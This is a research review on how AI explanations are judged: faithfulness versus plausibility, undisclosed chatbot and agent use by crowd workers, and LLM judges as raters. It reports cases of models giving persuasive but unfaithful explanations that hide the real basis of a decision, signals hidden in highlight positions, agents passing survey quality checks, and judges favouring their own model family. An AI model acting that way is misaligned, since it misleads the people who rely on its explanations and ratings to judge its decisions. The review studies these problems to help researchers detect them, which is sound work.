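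Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call plausibility the wrong goal. People explain things to teach, to assign blame or to persuade someone that a decision was right, among other reasons. Persuasion serves the explainer, but someone who asks an AI system for an explanation usually wants to understand the decision so that they can judge whether it was sound. If the system is wrong, a faithful explanation shows them an honest mistake, while a persuasive one misleads them as a lie would.

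They don't think faithfulness is enough either. Some classifiers have two parts, one that selects words from a text and one that makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words are then faithful in a strict sense, because the second part receives nothing else. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it was so short. The first part might treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, but select "disappointed" because people prefer that kind of reason. The highlight looks sensible and accurately shows what the second part received, but it hides the prejudice that decided the outcome.

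Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlighted words could carry hidden signals by training another classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On news articles about four topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, it predicted the label correctly for 35% to 42% of the articles, depending on the method that produced the highlights. The positions therefore contained information about the label that readers wouldn't notice, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the original classifiers used it.

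They propose making sure that an explanation means what readers take it to mean. For highlights, the model would first make its prediction from the full text, and then words would be selected and checked to see that they alone lead to the same prediction. Readers can then treat the words as evidence for the decision without assuming that the model ignored the rest of the text. People can still help evaluate explanations if researchers ask them what they now believe about the model and compare those beliefs with the results of experiments on it, as Levy and colleagues did. Asking whether the explanation is convincing would not allow this comparison.

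Plausibility is a proper goal when nobody needs to know how the model works. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorized the answer. Explaining this faithfully would teach the student nothing, while 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shows how to calculate it. Much the same applies to justifying an answer, since a reader who can check every step of a proof has good reason to accept the theorem, regardless of how anyone found the proof.

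In both cases the explanation has to be correct as well as convincing. A student who doesn't yet know what a factorial is might be equally satisfied with 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15. Researchers who want to use plausibility ratings to choose explanations for teaching should collect the ratings from people who know the subject, then test whether students who read the highest-rated explanations can solve the next problem by themselves.

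## When language models do the rating

Some crowd workers hand their tasks to a chatbot, so a research team that pays people for ratings may receive a language model's ratings without knowing it. Other teams choose to replace raters with an LLM judge. They can compare the judge's ratings with people's before relying on it, but a team can't do this for a chatbot it doesn't know workers are using.

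### Chatbot use among crowd workers

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), from the Swiss university EPFL, gives an early estimate of hidden chatbot use among crowd workers. Around June 1, 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers. To detect chatbot-written summaries, they trained a classifier on workers' summaries from a 2019 study, which predates ChatGPT, and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on test summaries.

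The classifier labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic at a 50% confidence threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because there are so few summaries, the confidence intervals for these two figures are wide and together range from 20% to 61%.

The researchers had also logged keystrokes and pasting. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is weak reassurance, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still label all five correctly about one time in six. The summaries with pasted text are better evidence. Thirteen of them shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged ten of those thirteen, as one would expect if workers had pasted a chatbot's output.

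Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July and estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. They then tested ways to prevent this in an experiment with 720 people. Directly asking workers not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimated share using one from 27.6% to 15.9%. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page admitted using it.

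These percentages don't apply to plausibility ratings, where chatbot use is probably rarer but harder to detect. Writing a summary takes a person about four minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, so workers paid by the task have a strong incentive to use a chatbot. Raters in the acceptability study spent seven or eight seconds on each explanation. Copying the question, answer and explanation into a chatbot takes longer than that, so using one for each rating would lower a worker's hourly pay. Detection is harder because a click on "weak yes" contains no text for a classifier to examine.

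### AI agents in online studies

An AI agent changes the worker's incentive because it can read the screen and fill in the whole form while the worker does something else. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood built such an agent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* finds that agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

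Agents seem to answer far fewer surveys than they could. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports that in a comparison of 5,200 participants, agents made up 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. The totals match, so these are probably the same data, and the thirteenth company was probably Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

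Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in this result, but independent evidence is consistent with it. In surveys with 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. It found no participants using browser agents. Low rates may also depend on bot protection. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study without it that received many answers that seemed to come from bots.

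AI-assisted submissions can be rare overall and still seriously distort the ratings in one batch. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also describes them as "routinely approved" in the rest of its title. If agents supply 1% of a batch's ratings and score explanations 20 points higher than people do, they raise the average rating by 0.2 points. But one account could supply a third of the ratings in an *e-ViL* batch, and an agent using that account would raise the average by almost seven points.

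Some checks still separate people from agents. Çelebi, Exley and colleagues compared Prolific respondents with 240 agent runs in a March 2026 study cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). In that study, 98% of the respondents passed a video attention check, compared with only 17% of the agents. Almost no respondents connected from the kind of server address typical of agents. In a test described in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Prolific's own bot check correctly classified all 125 people and all 125 runs by five agents. With only 125 agent runs, the true miss rate could still be about 2%, and new agents may be better at evading the check.

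When agents are rare, even a good check flags mostly people. If 10 of 1,000 accounts belong to agents, the video check would stop about eight of them, along with about 20 people. Failing the check is a good reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not to refuse payment.

Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but this reveals nothing when a form only requires clicks. Researchers could fix this by asking annotators to type a reason for a few ratings. Response times are less dependable. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* reports that its researchers suspected bots in their own Prolific data because of the timing of responses, but later accepted that such patterns were not enough to establish that bots were there.

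### How an LLM judge produces a rating

Researchers prompt an LLM judge with the same material that a human rater would see, plus a rubric that lists the criteria and the answers allowed for each. They may add a reference, such as a gold explanation, or a few examples that people have already rated. The model returns its ratings in a fixed format so that a program can collect them.

Wardatzky and colleagues compared language models with people as judges of explanations for film recommendations. They told each model to imagine looking for a film on a Friday evening. The prompt described three films from a user's history and gave the recommended film and its explanation. The model then rated six statements from 1 to 5, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", and wrote a short reason for each rating. The researchers used 14 models and could read 99.7% of the ratings. Many of the rest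 were unusable because a model had made up content or given an answer such as "true" instead of a number.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can rate the same explanation differently from one run to the next. Over five runs with low randomness, three of the 14 models gave identical ratings in over 70% of cases, but the least consistent did so in only 16.3%. Researchers can turn this randomness off, average several runs or combine several models. Averaging runs makes one model's ratings more stable but doesn't show how another model would rate the explanation.

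A rubric should ask only about things the judge can see. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, the questionnaire given to GPT-4o also asked about faithfulness, which a judge can't see.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers have people rate a sample of the same explanations and compare the two sets of ratings. High agreement can be misleading if nearly all the explanations are good.

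*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested three language models as judges of 24 explanations of why a program had failed. Twelve people with a background in software engineering passed or failed each explanation on four criteria, guided by a short description of the true cause. The models applied the same rubric 12 times to each explanation. The last column of the table shows how often judges and people would agree by chance, calculated from the pass rates.

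| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Agreement with individual people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% | 85% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 57% |

The published figures don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91%, 78% and 90% of the time on those criteria, slightly more often than the real judges did. The figures also imply that the test contained no explanation that most people rejected on any of these criteria, so it couldn't show whether the judges would recognize one. To test that, a validation sample needs a fair number of bad explanations.

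Repeated runs of the same judge also agreed far more often than different people did. All 12 people agreed about clarity on only 17% of the explanations, whereas a judge's 12 runs all agreed on 74%. Three yes votes from one judge are therefore much weaker evidence than three from different people, so a rule that requires unanimous approval by three raters means little when all three votes come from one model.

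### Language models and crowd workers as coders

Some researchers argue that language models now match careful people better than crowd workers do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science papers. They gave the same written instructions for each task to 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three human coders. The coders were the researchers themselves, PhD students trained in political science.

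For each paper, crowd workers classified the 10 texts on which the language models agreed most with one another and the 10 on which they disagreed most. On these texts, the mean alpha with the human coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd workers. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference in alpha was 0.033 to 0.226. Because of how the texts were chosen, neither alpha is typical of ordinary texts.

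The tasks have little in common with plausibility rating. Coders answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a threat to security. The instructions defined the category, and coders were not supposed to rely on their own taste. The researchers drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited language models.

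A crowd worker who disagrees with three political scientists about climate security has probably applied the definition badly. But if the same worker finds an explanation unconvincing, that judgment is what a plausibility study is meant to measure. The climate security study is good evidence that language models can follow a coding rule, and it could justify using them to check whether an explanation repeats the question. It doesn't show that they can predict what ordinary readers find convincing.

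### Judges of explanations

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested automatic ratings of plausibility. They recruited 468 people through Prolific to rate 1,560 explanations by 13 models. Three people rated whether each explanation justified the gold label, using the four answer options and scores from *e-ViL*. All the explanations were for correct predictions.

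The researchers compared these scores with four automatic ones. The Acceptability score comes from the largest version of the filter by Wiegreffe and colleagues, which was trained on raters' votes. Themis, TigerScore and Auto-J are language models trained to evaluate many kinds of text. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human scores. TigerScore counts errors, so its correlations should be negative.

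| Score | Short sentence pairs | Claims checked against Wikipedia | Summaries of news articles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
| Themis | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.326 | 0.387 |
| TigerScore | −0.220 | −0.263 | −0.216 | −0.219 |
| Auto-J | −0.011 | 0.163 | 0.223 | 0.123 |

The Acceptability score probably did best because its training data were votes by similar raters on a similar question. This suggests that a few thousand relevant human ratings can help more than general skill at evaluating text. But the others were built on Llama models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and a current model might well do better than all four.

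Even the best correlation is too low for judging single explanations, and averaging the scores for each model doesn't help much. Across the 13 models, the correlation between average human and Acceptability scores, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.59. One model ranked third in the human ratings but ninth on Acceptability and eleventh on Themis. The human ranking is uncertain too, because each model had only 120 rated explanations and most of the averages were close together.

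In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, language-model judges and people gave similar average ratings to four of the five kinds of explanation. The table shows the average ratings out of 5 and lists each kind of explanation by what its prompt contained.

| Contents of the prompt | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
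| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The system's actual reason | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People and model judges both gave their lowest ratings to the short explanations that stated the system's actual reason, and the judges marked these down by half a point more. The judges also favored long texts slightly more than people did (a correlation of 0.506 with word count, compared with 0.458) and hard-to-read texts considerably more (−0.533 with reading ease, compared with −0.307). A team that used these judges to choose explanations would therefore tend to get even denser text than human raters would choose.

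People disagreed with each other more than the model judges did. Among people who saw the same kind of explanation, alpha was only 0.04 to 0.11. For the short explanations on which the judges differed least, the standard deviation between raters was 0.55 points for judges and 1.26 for people. A panel of fourteen judges can therefore seem reliable while missing most of the variation in readers' opinions.

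Expert ratings have been harder for language models to match. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied passages that supposedly explain why the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Two computer methods and one legal expert each selected passages from ten cases. A second expert then said whether each of the 30 sets supported the outcome and whether it was sufficient to decide the case.

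Three open-weight models answered the same questions. One model had the best agreement with the expert, a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), on whether the passages were sufficient. Giving it examples of the expert's judgments lowered its kappa to 0.30. Examples raised another model's kappa from −0.23 to 0.15 on whether the passages supported the outcome. These results are too unstable to justify replacing the expert.

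However, many of the computer-selected passages these judges rated were broken fragments such as "stated that, based" rather than free-text explanations. The study also compared the models with only one expert, so it can't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the first any better than the models did.

### Average ratings and particular readers

Agreement with average ratings doesn't show that a judge can predict what a particular audience will find plausible. Suppose specialists give explanation A a score of 20 and explanation B a score of 80, while lay readers do the opposite. With equal numbers of specialists and lay readers, each explanation averages 50. A judge that scores both explanations at 50 matches the averages, but its scores differ from every reader's by 30 points.

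The best model judge in the film study reached an alpha of 0.446 with people, far above the agreement among the people. It was probably compared with their average ratings, since no judge could agree that closely with individuals who agreed so little with one another. Averaging removes differences between readers, so an alpha computed this way measures only how well the judge predicts the average rating.

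A team can tell a language model to rate explanations as a doctor or a patient would, but the team then needs ratings from doctors or patients to check whether this works. It can't check with ratings from a general crowd, or with a model trained on crowd votes, because that model may reproduce the crowd's taste wherever researchers use it.

### Shared errors and a preference for one's own text

Combining several judges helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Language models learn from much of the same text, so some of their errors are likely to coincide.

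Model judges can also make the same errors as people, and these shared errors raise the measured agreement between them. In the film study, both people and judges preferred explanations with invented details to those based on the system's actual reason. A judge that penalized the invented details would have agreed less with the human raters. Researchers who care about truth as well as plausibility need to check facts separately.

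A judge's preference for its own text is more damaging because it can reverse a comparison. Wardatzky and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favored answers from their own model family and answers that came later in a list. Suppose people would give model A 60 points and model B 63, and the judge adds five points to anything from A's family. A then wins by two points. This bias raises only one model's score, whereas a strict human rater lowers both. Subtracting the score of the gold explanations doesn't remove the bias, because people wrote those explanations.

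Porbeck and colleagues used gpt-5-mini both to write all 24 explanations and as one of the three judges. It passed fewer explanations than either of the other judges on every criterion, so it showed no obvious favoritism. But because gpt-5-mini wrote every explanation, the study couldn't test whether it would have rated another model's work more harshly. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing judges from model families that aren't in the comparison and by varying the order of the explanations.

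A similar bias can arise when one model both selects explanations and scores the result. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version of the Acceptability model to choose training examples, which might have inflated their Acceptability scores. When they repeated the selection with Themis, the average score barely changed, from 0.307 to 0.303. Other teams could easily run the same check.

### Combining judges with human ratings

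Model judges are cheap enough to rate far more explanations than people can. The 14 judges in the film study produced almost nine million ratings, while the 216 people gave about 10,000. The same judge can also rate explanations from every model in a comparison, which avoids the differences in strictness between separate groups of raters. If the judge's weights are public, another team can use it to rate new models' explanations years later.

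Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using language model judges early, to narrow many explanations to a few for people to rate. This seems sensible as long as the judges discard only clear failures. In the study, a shortlist of one would have missed the kind of explanation that people liked best.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending people the texts that language models disagree about, because human coders tended to disagree about the same ones. This probably doesn't work for plausibility, because in the film study people disagreed almost as much about explanations that the model judges had rated consistently as about those the judges disagreed on.

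A random subsample is more useful, because it allows researchers to correct the judge's average. Nakamura and colleagues use such a correction to estimate how many texts are ambiguous, and it works for plausibility scores too. The adjusted score for explanation *i* is

*J*ᵢ + (*S*ᵢ / π)(*H*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ)

where *J*ᵢ is the judge's score, *H*ᵢ is the human score, *S*ᵢ is 1 if people rated the explanation and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that they rated it. The average of the adjusted scores estimates the average that people would have given to the whole set.

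Suppose a judge gives 3,000 explanations an average of 72, and people rate a random 300 of them, so π is 0.1. If people's scores for those 300 average eight points below the judge's, the correction lowers the overall average from 72 to 64. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, whatever the direction of the bias.

The correction removes bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the judge is fairly good. Suppose human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 300 human scores alone give a standard error of 1.7 points. Adding a judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with people's lowers it to 1.2, about as good as having people rate 650 explanations. With a correlation of 0.48, close to that of the Acceptability score, the standard error is 1.8, so the judge doesn't improve precision. Multiplying this weaker judge's scores by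 about a half before applying the formula lowers the standard error to about 1.5.

The subsample has to be random, because a correction calculated from explanations chosen for their difficulty would be wrong for the rest. It should also include enough explanations from each model to calculate a separate correction for that model. A single correction for the whole set would not remove a judge's bias toward models from its own family.

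All of this assumes that the human ratings came from people. If some workers used an agent, the correction would pull the judge's scores partly toward another language model's. A team that needs people to rate only 300 explanations can afford a video check, typed reasons and better pay for every rater.
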